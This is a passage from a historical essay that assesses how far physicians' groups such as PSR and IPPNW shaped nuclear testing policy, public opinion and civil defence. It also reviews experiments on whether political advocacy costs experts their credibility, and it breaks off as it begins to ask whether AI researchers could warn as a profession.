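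IPPNW received UNESCO's peace education prize in 1984 and the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. It then had more than 145,000 physicians and health professionals in 40 countries according to the Nobel record, or 135,000 doctors according to Lown's memoir. IPPNW grew so fast partly because it was a federation. When a national group affiliated, as PSR did in 1983 or 1984, all its members were added at once, so the total is not a count of people who each read a statement and decided to sign it. In the Soviet Union, where the Party controlled contacts with foreigners, membership is even weaker evidence of what an individual doctor believed.

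Neither organisation kept to one subject. PSR made the environment a major focus in 1990, and by 1991 it had also taken up the economy, health care, education, drugs and AIDS. Leaning defended this by arguing that disarmament depends on what a society values, and wrote with some pride that PSR's mission had finally come to match its name. IPPNW began a programme on small arms and gun violence in 2001. Some of these additions were well within doctors' competence, since they know a good deal about gunshot wounds and AIDS, but they had nothing on the economy comparable to a count of burn beds.

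## Did the physicians change nuclear policy or public opinion?

Physicians and their admirers say that physicians helped bring about four changes: the 1963 treaty that moved American and Soviet nuclear tests underground, the popularity of the nuclear freeze in the early 1980s, the Soviet decision to stop testing in 1985, and the failure of Ronald Reagan's civil defence plans. Most of these claims come from people who took part in the events and were speaking years later. Newspapers and government documents from the time support some of their memories and contradict others.

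### The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty

In accounts of its history, PSR has linked the treaty to its founders' work, especially the discovery of radioactive strontium in children's teeth. But scientists and volunteers in St. Louis started the tooth survey in the late 1950s, about two years before Lown's group first met. A physician, Louise Reiss, ran the survey in its early years, so medicine had a part in it before PSR existed.

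The survey worked because the body treats strontium much as it treats calcium. Strontium-90 from a nuclear test drifts down onto pasture, passes through cows into milk, and ends up in children's growing teeth and bones. Its half-life is about thirty years. Baby teeth fall out naturally, so parents could post them to the researchers. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel (2024) reports in *Not just Oppenheimer* that the survey collected 320,000 teeth, with easily measurable levels of strontium-90.

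PSR's best-known early work, the 1962 papers on a nuclear attack on Boston, dealt with the danger of war rather than the danger of testing. A reader could accept every casualty figure in them and still think the country should continue testing.

Pressure for a test ban was also older than PSR. In 1954 fallout from an American test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them, which caused an international outcry. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling and his allies gathered signatures from 11,000 scientists opposed to atmospheric testing. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev stopped testing in 1958, and President Eisenhower did the same five months later. That began the negotiations that eventually produced the treaty, according to *Citizen Scientist*, a long interview about von Hippel's career (Von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019). Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's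 science adviser, later gave much of the credit for persuading Kennedy to Pauling and the campaign groups Women Strike for Peace and SANE, but did not name PSR.

Even these campaigns had not persuaded Khrushchev by 1961. That year Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, told him that most of the large tests planned were unnecessary. Sakharov recalled that Khrushchev answered that he would be a jellyfish if he listened to such people. Khrushchev agreed to the test ban treaty two years later. The science of fallout had changed little in between, but the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought him and Kennedy close to war.

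The crisis probably explains the treaty's timing better than its terms. The two governments had failed to agree on banning underground tests because Kennedy, under pressure from his generals, wanted at least five or six inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev would allow no more than two or three. Leaving underground tests out of the treaty avoided this dispute and suited a public that worried mainly about fallout. The arms race went on, and by one private group's count the two powers had carried out 925 underground tests between the treaty and 1985. The tooth survey may well have helped make fallout the issue politicians had to settle. PSR was two years old and writing about something else, so it could have added only a little.

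### American opinion and the nuclear freeze

In 1980 the arms researcher Randall Forsberg drafted the founding appeal for the freeze, a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The physicians did not invent the freeze, but they claim to have helped prepare the public for it. Lown told the sociologist Metta Spencer in an interview, *Lown, Bernard* (Spencer, 1994), that doctors had shaped American opinion with a "bombing run" all over the country, meaning their city-by-city talks. In IPPNW's *1985 Nobel Peace Prize Statement* (1985), the Norwegian Nobel Committee likewise credited the organisation with adding to the pressure of public opposition. *Dr. Muller and the IPPNW*, a profile of one of the founders, quotes two sociologists who thought "medicalization", or treating disarmament as a matter of health and survival,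 was among the most overlooked causes of the decade's activism.

The movement was large. City councils and state legislatures passed freeze resolutions, and almost a million people gathered in New York in the summer of 1982, according to the foreword to Lown's memoir. The House of Representatives voted for a freeze in 1983. In polls that year, an average of about 72 percent of Americans favoured a freeze and 20 percent opposed it.

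It is less clear that many people had changed their minds. Large majorities had already favoured an arms agreement with the Soviet Union in the late 1970s, and a proposal that both sides stop is easy to agree with. A better measure is the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll that asked about defence spending in the same words before and after the campaign. The share of Americans who said the country spent too little on defence fell from more than half in 1980 to about a quarter in 1983. But Reagan had raised military spending sharply in the meantime, so many people who wanted more may have felt they had got it.

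About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City, on 20 November 1983. Its main character is a doctor, and much of it takes place in a hospital full of burned and irradiated patients whom he cannot help, so the film put the physicians' argument before a far larger audience than any symposium had. Researchers who interviewed people shortly before and after the broadcast mostly found that viewers thought and worried more about nuclear war but barely changed their views on arms policy. One evening of television is a weaker intervention than three years of local meetings, and most people had already heard the message by then. Still, the result suggests that vivid accounts of casualties do more to make people care about nuclear war than to change which policy they prefer.

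The main rival explanation for the movement is the Reagan administration's talk of fighting a nuclear war, which *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) says provoked the campaign. In *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* (2013), the historian Lawrence Wittner gives activists much of the credit for the avoidance of nuclear war since 1945. But according to a Wilson Center essay on the European movement, he also thinks the peace movement grew and shrank with perceived nuclear crises. Western Europe also had enormous protests in these years, over new American missiles. Fear of war was evidently enough to produce a mass movement in several countries at once, and the same fear had revived PSR.

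The physicians probably made the American movement larger and more respectable. It is hard to say by how much without comparing the cities where doctors spoke with similar cities where they did not.

The movement affected how Reagan talked. Lown's example is a message that Reagan sent to IPPNW's 1983 congress in Amsterdam, after refusing to send one in the two previous years. It said that nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Lown called this a break with earlier policy, and thought the White House had tested the line on the doctors before using it in the 1984 election. But Reagan had already said almost the same thing in a radio address on 17 April 1982, in which he also told people protesting against nuclear war that he was with them. He was responding to the freeze campaign, of which the doctors were one part.

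Reagan did not adopt the freeze. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear Freeze campaign* reports that officials planned what Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, called "a huge effort" to counter it, so they at least thought it mattered. Reagan still opposed the freeze when he won 49 states in 1984.

### The Soviet test moratorium

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and kept extending the halt until early 1987. In its list of milestones, IPPNW says that it called for a moratorium a few weeks before the Soviet announcement, and that Lown and Chazov later helped persuade Gorbachev to extend the halt.

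Lown thought that arms negotiators would never get anywhere, and since 1983 he had wanted one side to take a visible step on its own and invite the other to match it. A halt to testing seemed the obvious first step. On his many visits to Moscow he argued for it with scientists, who mostly agreed, and with the diplomat Alexander Bessmertnykh, who did not. Bessmertnykh predicted that a halt would make headlines once, that the Americans would ignore it, and that the West would accuse the Soviet Union of breaking its word when it finally tested again. Lown replied that the Western public would force a response. He admitted to Spencer that Bessmertnykh had been right about the press.

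Chazov resisted too, because foreign governments would take anything he said as Soviet policy. In January 1985, minutes before a press conference in the office of the mayor of Los Angeles, he rejected two drafts of a statement calling for a halt, then signed a third as a horrified Communist Party official stood beside him. Lown believed that leaders in Moscow would have assumed the dying Konstantin Chernenko, then head of the party, had approved it. If so, Chazov had briefly set Soviet foreign policy without intending to, but Lown said he had no way of knowing what the leadership thought.

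In the following months, another group appears to have had more influence than the physicians. On 18 January 1985 the Center for Defense Information, a Washington organisation that included retired officers, wrote to Chernenko proposing a moratorium on nuclear tests. Reagan's officials had just turned down its proposal for a worldwide ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests* reports that the Soviet ambassador brought a reply to the center's office in April, and that two days later the Soviet news agency Tass announced a moratorium from 6 August and said Moscow had agreed to it at the center's urging.

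So the Soviet government had named the date months before the IPPNW appeal that supposedly came weeks before the decision. Lown also told Spencer that officials at a Moscow banquet in May told him privately that his idea had won. By then, an American newspaper had already reported it. Tass may also have credited the center as a courtesy, since a government that wants to impress American activists has good reason to say it is taking their advice.

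IPPNW could answer that the April offer was ambiguous. The Tass report implied that the Soviet Union would stop testing regardless of what the Americans did, but the message to the center made the halt conditional on other nuclear powers accepting it. By summer the halt was unilateral, as Lown had urged for two years. That is a fair point, though other people close to Gorbachev also favoured a unilateral halt, and von Hippel thinks Khrushchev's 1958 moratorium may have partly inspired it.

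The claim about the extension is stronger. On 6 November 1985, in a statement that the United Nations circulated, Gorbachev said that continuing the moratorium into 1986 depended entirely on the United States. The United States did not join, but in January he extended it for three months anyway. Lown and Chazov had met him before the extension, soon after they collected the Nobel Prize in December, so the timing is such that the meeting could have influenced his decision.

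But Gorbachev also met Reagan in Geneva in November, during those ten weeks. Time reported that on 5 December, before the Nobel ceremony, he wrote to offer American inspections if Reagan joined the moratorium, so he was already looking for ways to keep it going. He then announced the extension as part of a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by the year 2000, which he could hardly have presented while resuming tests.

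Another piece of evidence is a message Gorbachev sent Lown for his retirement in 1993, written on a copy of the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. Gorbachev wrote that the treaty would probably not have happened without Lown's help. This is remarkable praise, but people tend to be generous in retirement messages. When Spencer asked Lown how Gorbachev had come to accept the treaty, Lown said he did not know whether any foreigner had influenced the decision and suggested that she ask the Pugwash scientists.

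### Velikhov and the American physicists

Yevgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, advised Gorbachev on the weapons themselves. He accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984, three months before Gorbachev became leader, and soon became a close adviser. Velikhov's advice was well timed because Gorbachev, a former party secretary from a farming region, had first dealt with nuclear questions only about five years before he took power, according to the historian Vladislav Zubok in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*.

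Velikhov already knew several American physicists. In 1983 he set up a committee of Soviet scientists, which wrote an open letter asking American colleagues whether they still opposed missile defence. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a small arms-control group that von Hippel chaired, replied that they did, and visits followed, including a first trip to Moscow (FAS, 1983). Lown says that he introduced von Hippel to Velikhov at the Amsterdam congress that year and told them to work together. Von Hippel and colleagues say the relationship began with the letters. Both accounts may be true, and if Lown's is, the introduction could be the most useful thing IPPNW did for the test ban.

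The Reagan administration suggested that the Soviets might be cheating with small tests in Kazakhstan. In October 1985, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov proposed to von Hippel that independent outsiders monitor the site. Von Hippel found three candidates. An international group of parliamentarians could not take part unless the United States joined the moratorium, and the US government would not let its geological survey go. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, which quickly raised $1 million. Its seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July 1986.

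They moved too quickly for the Soviet leadership to stop them. Velikhov told von Hippel that hardliners in the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, strongly opposed the project, and that Gorbachev suggested afterwards that they drop it. Velikhov said he replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there."

Later that month von Hippel gave Gorbachev a short lecture with an overhead projector. Opponents of a ban had argued that the Soviets could wait for an earthquake and set off a bomb while the ground was shaking. Von Hippel showed a recording, made in Norway, of an earthquake in the Aleutian Islands. Most of an earthquake's signal is at low frequencies. Once he had filtered those out, the signal of a Soviet test stood out, although the bomb had only a few percent of the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima. Gorbachev was reserved, but the meeting was on the front page of *Pravda* the next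 day.

The monitoring began eleven months after the moratorium, so it cannot explain why Gorbachev stopped testing. But it did address the objection that had defeated a complete ban in 1962, which was that cheating might go undetected, and seismologists knew more about detecting tests than anyone else involved. Doctors could explain why nuclear war would be a catastrophe, which Gorbachev already believed, but not how to detect cheating.

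There is also better documentary evidence that the physicists reached Gorbachev. In February 1987 von Hippel and a colleague visited Sakharov, whom the Politburo had just let return from exile, and discussed deep cuts in weapons. The KGB had bugged the apartment and sent Gorbachev a transcript. Someone, presumably Gorbachev, underlined factual statements about the balance of forces. Evangelista later obtained a copy from the opened archives and gave it to von Hippel. Evangelista credits disarmament supporters, including the physicians, with influencing Soviet policy on testing, but he does not single the physicians out.

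### Gorbachev's own aims and the American reply

Gorbachev had reasons to stop testing that were unrelated to doctors or physicists. A ban would have slowed American work on new warheads and on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile defence. A halt also made Reagan look like the obstacle to peace. According to an American government analysis from August 1986 (in the Reagan Library's *USSR* folder of papers on Gorbachev's speeches), he had extended the moratorium mainly to appeal to Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States.

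A secret Soviet memorandum, the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), supports that reading. Senior officials wrote on 8 December that the halt had been politically very important, but that the Americans had carried out 23 tests during it and further restraint might harm Soviet security. They proposed to resume testing after the first American test of 1987, and to announce this late in the week, when Western news coverage was fullest. Their list of whom to inform beforehand included governments and international officials, but no physicians or scientists.

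But a leader who wants to win over Western critics cares what they ask for, so the movement could still have had some influence under this explanation. Von Hippel believes the freeze campaign showed Gorbachev and his advisers that the arms industry did not simply control American opinion, and that negotiation might work. The moratorium also met with unease at home. Soviet commentators hinted that the military was unhappy, and Gorbachev acknowledged letters from citizens alarmed that the Americans were still testing. In his televised speech of 18 August 1986, which extended the halt to the end of the year, he said that "physicists and physicians" had supported it. He may have used them mainly as political cover, but their support was useful to him in defending the moratorium at home.

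The United States never joined the test pause. According to The Press' *Moscow calls again for test pause* (1985), Reagan said the United States needed to carry out tests the Soviets had already done, and Moscow declined his invitation to send observers to the Nevada test site. He responded to the offer of inspections by proposing that experts meet to discuss verification. That week, the United States exploded a device in Nevada as part of its missile defence research. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, much as Bessmertnykh had predicted.

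Congress was more receptive. In December 1985, forty-six senators urged Reagan to resume test-ban talks. In August 1986, a month after the seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan, the House voted to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviets did the same. Von Hippel and his colleagues credit the seismologists' monitoring for the vote, perhaps a little too much, since the senators had written to Reagan before it began. The Senate did not agree until 1992, and the law that stopped American testing passed that October, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

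### Reagan's civil defence plans

In 1982 Reagan proposed to spend $4.2 billion over seven years on civil defence. The main idea was "crisis relocation", moving people from likely target areas to the countryside if war seemed likely. Congress gave the programme far less than he wanted, many local governments refused to take part, and federal officials abandoned the relocation plans in the mid-1980s.

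The physicians' knowledge applied directly to evacuation planning. They had argued since 1962 that shelters near an explosion would not save the people in them, and evacuees who survived an attack would have lacked the doctors and hospitals they needed. PSR campaigned against the plans, and this very likely had some effect on city councils that were deciding whether to cooperate.

Lown claimed much more influence for the physicians. He told Spencer that the discussion among IPPNW doctors on Soviet television in June 1982 ended American alarm about Soviet civil defence, which advocates had used to argue for an American programme. One of the doctors had said on air that such preparations were a deception and could not work. Lown also remembered a newspaper column that credited doctors with saving the country $3 billion, but he could not remember the columnist's name.

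The broadcast is an unlikely cause because the American networks had turned it down, so few Americans could have seen it at the time. The participants also remember it differently. IPPNW's milestones describe it as live, but Lown said they had recorded it two days earlier.

Crisis relocation had plenty of other problems. Local officials doubted that anyone could evacuate a big city in time, or house and feed its people in small towns afterwards, and these doubts required no medical expertise. Since the 1950s, Congress had often given civil defence less money than presidents requested. To show that the physicians made the difference, a historian would need council minutes or congressional testimony in which officials adopted the medical argument and then voted accordingly, not just Lown's recollection.

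### Grading the four claims

From best to least supported, the claims rank as follows.

1. American opinion and the freeze. The physicians reached a great many people and several independent observers thought they mattered. The claim holds if it means that they strengthened a movement which Reagan's policies would have produced anyway. The evidence that they changed many people's policy views is weak.

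2. The Soviet moratorium. They may have helped with the extension of January 1986, since they had a private meeting at the right moment and Gorbachev later cited physicians' support in public. Their claim to have prompted the original halt is much weaker, and the physicists did more to make a test ban workable.

3. Civil defence. The argument was sound and the plans did fail, so some influence is likely. It ranks below the moratorium because the evidence for a specific effect comes down to one man's memory.

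4. The Partial Test Ban Treaty. Doctors and scientists outside PSR helped turn the public against fallout. PSR itself arrived after the negotiations had begun, and nothing in the record suggests that the treaty would have been different without it.

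## Does taking a political position cost experts their credibility?

Any influence the physicians had on testing or civil defence depended on people believing that they spoke as doctors. Their critics said they were instead using a respected profession to campaign for one side of a political dispute. This is a charge of politicization, the process by which people come to see expert claims as serving a party, an ideology or an interest. The critics were partly right, but it is harder to tell how much trust the doctors lost as a result. The best evidence comes from later experiments about other experts.

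### What the critics said

The most familiar complaint was that doctors understood burns and radiation but not deterrence. The serious version was that their campaign could have made war more likely. Deterrence works only if an enemy believes a government would use its weapons. Doctors might weaken that belief by frightening Western voters, while Soviet citizens could not restrain their leaders however frightened they were.

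Lown and his colleagues could cite their argument for prevention and point out that they had given the same warning on Soviet television. Neither point shows that a freeze or a test ban would have made war less likely. So the charge applies to the physicians' policy proposals but not to their casualty estimates. The doctors' ignorance of deterrence also did not prove the strategists right, since the strategists had never observed a nuclear war either.

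Critics also said that a joint body with Soviet doctors served Soviet policy. Some American doctors expected this before IPPNW existed. *Origins of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Abrams, 1994) quotes a letter from one who refused to support the project because the Russians might use it to suggest that American policy was so warlike that even prominent physicians had to reject it. James Muller, a Harvard cardiologist and IPPNW co-founder, showed this letter and another to the Soviet delegation in Geneva in December 1980. Mikhail Kuzin, a Soviet surgeon, shouted at him, drew a map of the American bases around the Soviet Union and walked out. At dinner, Kuzin told Muller that the Soviet doctors had the same kind of problem at home, which was why they all had to "stick to the medical path".

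The critics had facts to support them. All three Soviet founders were close to the leadership, and Chazov was a senior health official. By the end of 1985 the Soviet affiliate had more than 60,000 of IPPNW's 145,000 members, about twice as many as PSR had. Western members, unlike Soviet members, could attack their own governments' policies outside IPPNW, so the movement as a whole was bound to criticize Washington more than Moscow.

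Most American editorials were favourable after the Nobel announcement in October 1985, according to Abrams, but Forbes accused the doctors of attacking the United States more readily than the Soviet Union, and a Wall Street Journal editorial called the prize a fraud. *Another Nobel Controversy* (Wittner, 2009) collects these attacks and others that called the Soviet doctors Kremlin agents and the Western ones dupes.

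Nothing in this record shows that the Western doctors took instructions from Moscow, and their Soviet broadcast did not help Moscow's civil defence programme. The milder charge, that IPPNW was useful to Soviet policy, is true. It campaigned for a halt to nuclear testing, which Gorbachev wanted and Reagan did not, and Gorbachev cited the physicians when he defended his moratorium. Outsiders will have trouble telling an independent organisation whose position suits a government from one that takes the government's instructions.

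### Chazov and the Sakharov letter

In 1973 Chazov signed a letter from Soviet scientists denouncing Andrei Sakharov, the weapons designer turned dissident. Sakharov won the Nobel Peace Prize two years later, and in 1980 the government exiled him to the closed city of Gorky. He was still there when the Nobel Committee invited Chazov to Oslo to accept the same prize on IPPNW's behalf.

Once the letter came to light, the leaders of ten European Christian Democratic parties, including the West German chancellor Helmut Kohl, asked the committee to reconsider. A German television interviewer asked the committee's secretary, Jakob Sverdrup, whether any government had made such a request before. Sverdrup said that Hitler had made one in 1935 over the pacifist Carl von Ossietzky, who was then in a concentration camp. This answer had no bearing on what Chazov had signed, but Wittner reports that the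 embarrassed West German government dropped the matter.

Reporters pressed Chazov about the letter at a press conference in Oslo that December. Chronicles, an American magazine hostile to the award, quotes him as replying, "I did not expect questions addressed to me to start with this topic." Then Lev Novikov, a Soviet television reporter, had a cardiac arrest, and Soviet and American doctors in the room revived him. Lown told the journalists that they had just seen a parable of the movement, because the doctors had forgotten their differences in a crisis and saved a life. The coverage became friendlier almost immediately.

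IPPNW had also prepared a defence. Its public affairs director sent leaders in western Europe a memo advising them to cite the single-issue rule. The director also wrote that Muller and three colleagues had met Sakharov's relatives in 1984, and that Muller had examined the cardiograms of Sakharov's wife, Elena Bonner. At the award ceremony, Lown argued that the most fundamental human right is the right to survive.

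This charge is justified. The single-issue rule can explain why IPPNW said nothing about Sakharov's exile, but Chazov acted politically when he signed a letter against a scientist who had urged his own government to limit nuclear tests. Chronicles supposed that the Kremlin had authorised the letter and perhaps written it. If so, Chazov may have had little choice, which would make him less guilty but also less independent. IPPNW could hardly have found a co-president with a clean record and the same access, since the Soviet system gave that access to people who signed such letters.

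### Helen Caldicott

Caldicott, a paediatrician and PSR's president during its revival, was the movement's most effective speaker and the colleague who worried the others most. In March 1980 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev answered an open letter from PSR, but President Carter did not. Caldicott wanted to attack the White House for its silence. Muller told her this would make PSR look like a pawn of the Soviet Union and refused to board their plane to Washington until she promised not to do it. Abrams recounts the episode from Muller's diary.

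She also went beyond the evidence. Her 1984 book *Missile Envy* explained the arms race partly by the psychology of the men who ran it, but she had no data to support this theory. Her later weak claims about radiation were more serious, because an audience has more reason to trust a paediatrician about radiation than about generals. In 2011 the journalist George Monbiot asked for her sources after a debate and found that she relied on an estimate of nearly a million deaths from the Chernobyl accident, when United Nations agencies had estimated several thousand.

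The charge is fair against Caldicott, but it does little to discredit the Boston papers of 1962, which other people wrote and anyone could check. PSR's members eventually removed her as president, but they did so because of how she led the organisation.

### Nuclear winter

Atmospheric scientists had a larger public dispute about overstatement. On 30 October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan described "nuclear winter" in *Parade*, a magazine that came with American Sunday newspapers. Cities burning in a nuclear war would send soot high into the atmosphere, where rain cannot easily wash it out, and the soot would absorb sunlight and leave the ground dark and cold. Sagan, Richard Turco and three colleagues published the technical paper in *Science* almost two months later. They calculated that a war of several thousand megatons could lower inland temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. In a companion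 paper, Sagan and a group of biologists wrote that they could not exclude human extinction.

The paper modelled a single column of air and acknowledged that it left out winds, seasons and oceans. Oceans store so much heat that they would keep much of the land warmer. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported in *Foreign Affairs* that a three-dimensional model gave roughly a third as much summer cooling as the single-column model. They now thought extinction extremely unlikely, though failed harvests could still starve many people.

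Critics said politics had driven the original estimate. Sagan had made that charge easier to make by publishing in a mass-market magazine first, and by arguing that arsenals should fall below a rough threshold for climatic catastrophe. That threshold depended on the least certain part of the science.

Most of the authors kept their standing among scientists. The American Physical Society gave them an award in 1985, and Turco won a MacArthur fellowship the following year. Sagan, the warning's best-known advocate, fared worse. In 1991 he predicted that smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells might disrupt farming in Asia, and he later admitted that too little of it had risen high enough. Members of the National Academy of Sciences voted against admitting him in 1992, but many of them disliked his popular work in general, so nuclear winter may have had little to do with it. The academy gave him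 a medal two years later.

Since 2007 several climate modellers, including Turco, have again found severe cooling that lasts for years, though others dispute how much soot a burning city would produce. The early estimate may prove more accurate than it looked in 1986, so its downward revision is poor evidence that the first authors were dishonest.

### Experiments on policy advocacy

These cases don't show how much the advocacy itself reduced trust, because nobody knows how the public would have judged the same people if they had kept quiet. Researchers can estimate this effect, within limits, by randomly assigning some people to read about an expert who takes a position and others to read about one who does not, then comparing how much each group trusts the expert.

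John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment in 2014 and published it in 2017. It involved 1,235 Americans, according to The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy*. Each read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. The versions ranged from a recent finding about carbon dioxide levels to a call for a specific policy. Participants found Wilson as credible when he urged limits on emissions from coal plants as when he only described the evidence. They found him slightly less credible when he called for more nuclear power plants, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*. The posts barely affected trust in scientists as a whole.

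This was a mild test. One of the researchers pointed out in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* that participants never saw the interview Wilson was promoting, and that none of his statements was openly partisan. Conservatives also found him less credible regardless of what he said. The climate scientist Simon Donner, quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), warned colleagues not to take the result as permission to advocate.

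The nuclear power result suggests that an expert's credibility depends more on what they propose than on whether they propose anything. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, tested this on 2,453 Americans, who read a newspaper article by the same fictional Dr Wilson. He either described a danger alone, or also proposed a measure that most people would accept or one that divides them. For flu, the acceptable measure was a law requiring signs about hand washing, and the divisive one was compulsory yearly flu shots. The table gives the change in his credibility on an eight-point scale, compared with describing the danger alone.

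| Topic | Widely acceptable measure | Divisive measure |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38 |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Climate change | +0.29 | +0.01 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |

Only the loss over flu shots and the three gains above 0.25 are statistically significant. That loss is modest, at about 0.27 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Part of the effect came from what readers thought of Wilson's motives, especially whether they thought he wanted to serve the public.

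### Party endorsements and political posts

The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden before the 2020 American election. The following summer, Zhang told half of a sample of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new visual design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023). Among Trump supporters, the news lowered trust in *Nature* by 0.85 standard deviations on whether it was well informed and by 0.63 on whether it was unbiased. It also lowered their trust in American scientists in general, by 0.13 and 0.16 on the same two questions. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed.

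To measure behaviour as well, Zhang offered participants a choice of sources for articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. About 37 percent of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for the article from *Nature*, against 23 percent of those who had learned of the endorsement. The journal's editors gained almost nothing from the endorsement, since the message barely changed anyone's view of which candidate was more competent.

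Individual scientists also lose credibility when they express partisan views. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) found that 44 percent of nearly 98,000 American academics on Twitter had posted a political opinion between 2016 and 2022, compared with 7 percent of other American users. They then asked 1,700 Americans to rate fictional academics whose profiles included political posts adapted from real ones, and repeated the experiment with 2,000 more. Respondents rated strongly Republican scientists 39 percent less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic scientists 11 percent less credible. The penalty was 9 percent for moderate Republicans and 7 percent for moderate Democrats. Most of the penalty came from respondents on the other political side. The researchers also surveyed academics, who had expected an even larger penalty.

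### Protest

Two recent studies of protest seem to disagree. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, had 2,856 Americans read about a demonstration against offshore drilling. In some versions a scientist endorsed it or took part, and in some the police arrested the protesters. The scientist's involvement neither reduced trust in environmental scientists nor increased support for the protesters' policy.

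Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) found in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* that activism reduced scientists' credibility. In their first experiment, 491 Americans rated a scientist who attended rallies as slightly less competent than one who gave talks and interviews, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. In the second, 636 Americans compared a scientist who only taught and did research with one arrested for blocking a railway. Trust in the activist's expertise was 0.63 standard deviations lower, and trust in the whole field was 0.25 lower.

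Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies compared. Dablander and colleagues asked about trust in the particular scientist only when he had endorsed the protest or joined it, so they could not measure how much trust he lost by getting involved at all. In the later study's first experiment, participants read that the non-activist presented findings "as a neutral expert", while the activist saw no strong divide between research and politics. Some of the difference in how participants rated them may reflect those descriptions rather than the rallies. Both studies' results are compatible with a small loss of credibility from lawful protest and a larger one from getting arrested.

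### Why the results differ

The scientist in Kotcher's study lost almost no credibility and *Nature* lost a great deal, mainly because they did different things. Readers of a statement about coal plants learn what a scientist thinks about coal, whereas a Trump supporter who reads an endorsement of Biden learns that the editors are on the other side and may reasonably wonder what else they have slanted. Zhang found that trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had not expected an endorsement as among those who were sure there had been one. So people were learning something about the journal, not just reacting to Biden's name.

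But experts do not control where this boundary lies. In 1984 Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president, supported the nuclear freeze, which put a doctor who had been giving the same talk since 1981 on one side of an election.

The outcomes also differ, because trusting a speaker is not the same as being persuaded. Trump supporters trusted *Nature* much less after the endorsement, but their belief in human-caused climate change did not change. The scientist at the drilling protest kept people's trust but did not change their views. Experts can persuade when they speak within their field. *Endorsements vs. information* reports that in October 2020 an endorsement by Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease specialist, raised Americans' intentions to take a Covid vaccine by 5.5 percentage points, with no clear difference between the parties. Lost trust may matter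 mostly later, when the expert has new information and part of the audience no longer seeks it.

Experts who take political positions may also lose less credibility in countries less divided than the United States, where nearly all these experiments took place. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed almost 72,000 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. According to Thürmer and colleagues' summary, about 54 percent supported advocacy by scientists and 20 percent opposed it. Cologna and her co-authors stress that right-wing politics was associated with distrust in some countries but not in others. In the United States, 67 percent of Democrats but only 35 percent of Republicans want scientists to take an active role in policy debates.

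### What an expert group can do

A group of experts can describe a danger, say it is urgent and call for action without much risk to its credibility. It may gain credibility by recommending a measure that most people find reasonable. If it backs a divisive policy, it will probably lose some trust among people who dislike that policy, but it may decide the policy is worth that loss. Taking a divisive position is easiest to justify when the position follows from what the profession knows, as the physicians' objection to city shelters did.

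On this evidence, experts lose more than they gain by endorsing a candidate. *Science shouldn't be political* (2026) goes further and argues that scientists should stay out of politics except in the rare cases where science gains more than it loses in public trust. The experiments support avoiding party politics much more strongly than they support avoiding positions on policy.

A single member can undo a group's neutrality with a stream of partisan posts or, in Chazov's case, something he had signed years earlier. A group cannot police all its members, but it can check spokespeople's records before choosing them and disclose who pays them. *Values in environmental research* reports that scientists who state their values may lose credibility, depending partly on whether the audience shares those values. But concealment probably damages credibility more once it is discovered, as with the arms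 controllers' contracts, and critics already look for such financial ties among people who warn about AI.

The experiments behind this advice tested single scientists or one journal, usually with a single short text, and Eos noted that people might react differently to a professional society. Results for climate scientists also may not apply to other fields. *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (2025), a study of 7,800 Americans, found that the link between ideology and trust varies by scientific occupation.

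The nuclear winter dispute suggests precautions less drastic than silence. A group can publish its technical work before the popular version, which would have required Sagan to wait less than two months. It can also give the whole range of estimates and avoid basing its policy on the most alarming one.

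## Do AI researchers agree enough to warn as a profession?

In 1962, physicians who described the effects of a hypothetical nuclear attack on Boston could draw on evidence from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. American and Japanese doctors had followed survivors there for well over a decade and recorded who was burned, at what distance from the explosion, and who fell ill later. The physicians had to extrapolate to a far larger bomb, but heat and blast follow physical laws, so anyone who doubted the result could redo the calculation.

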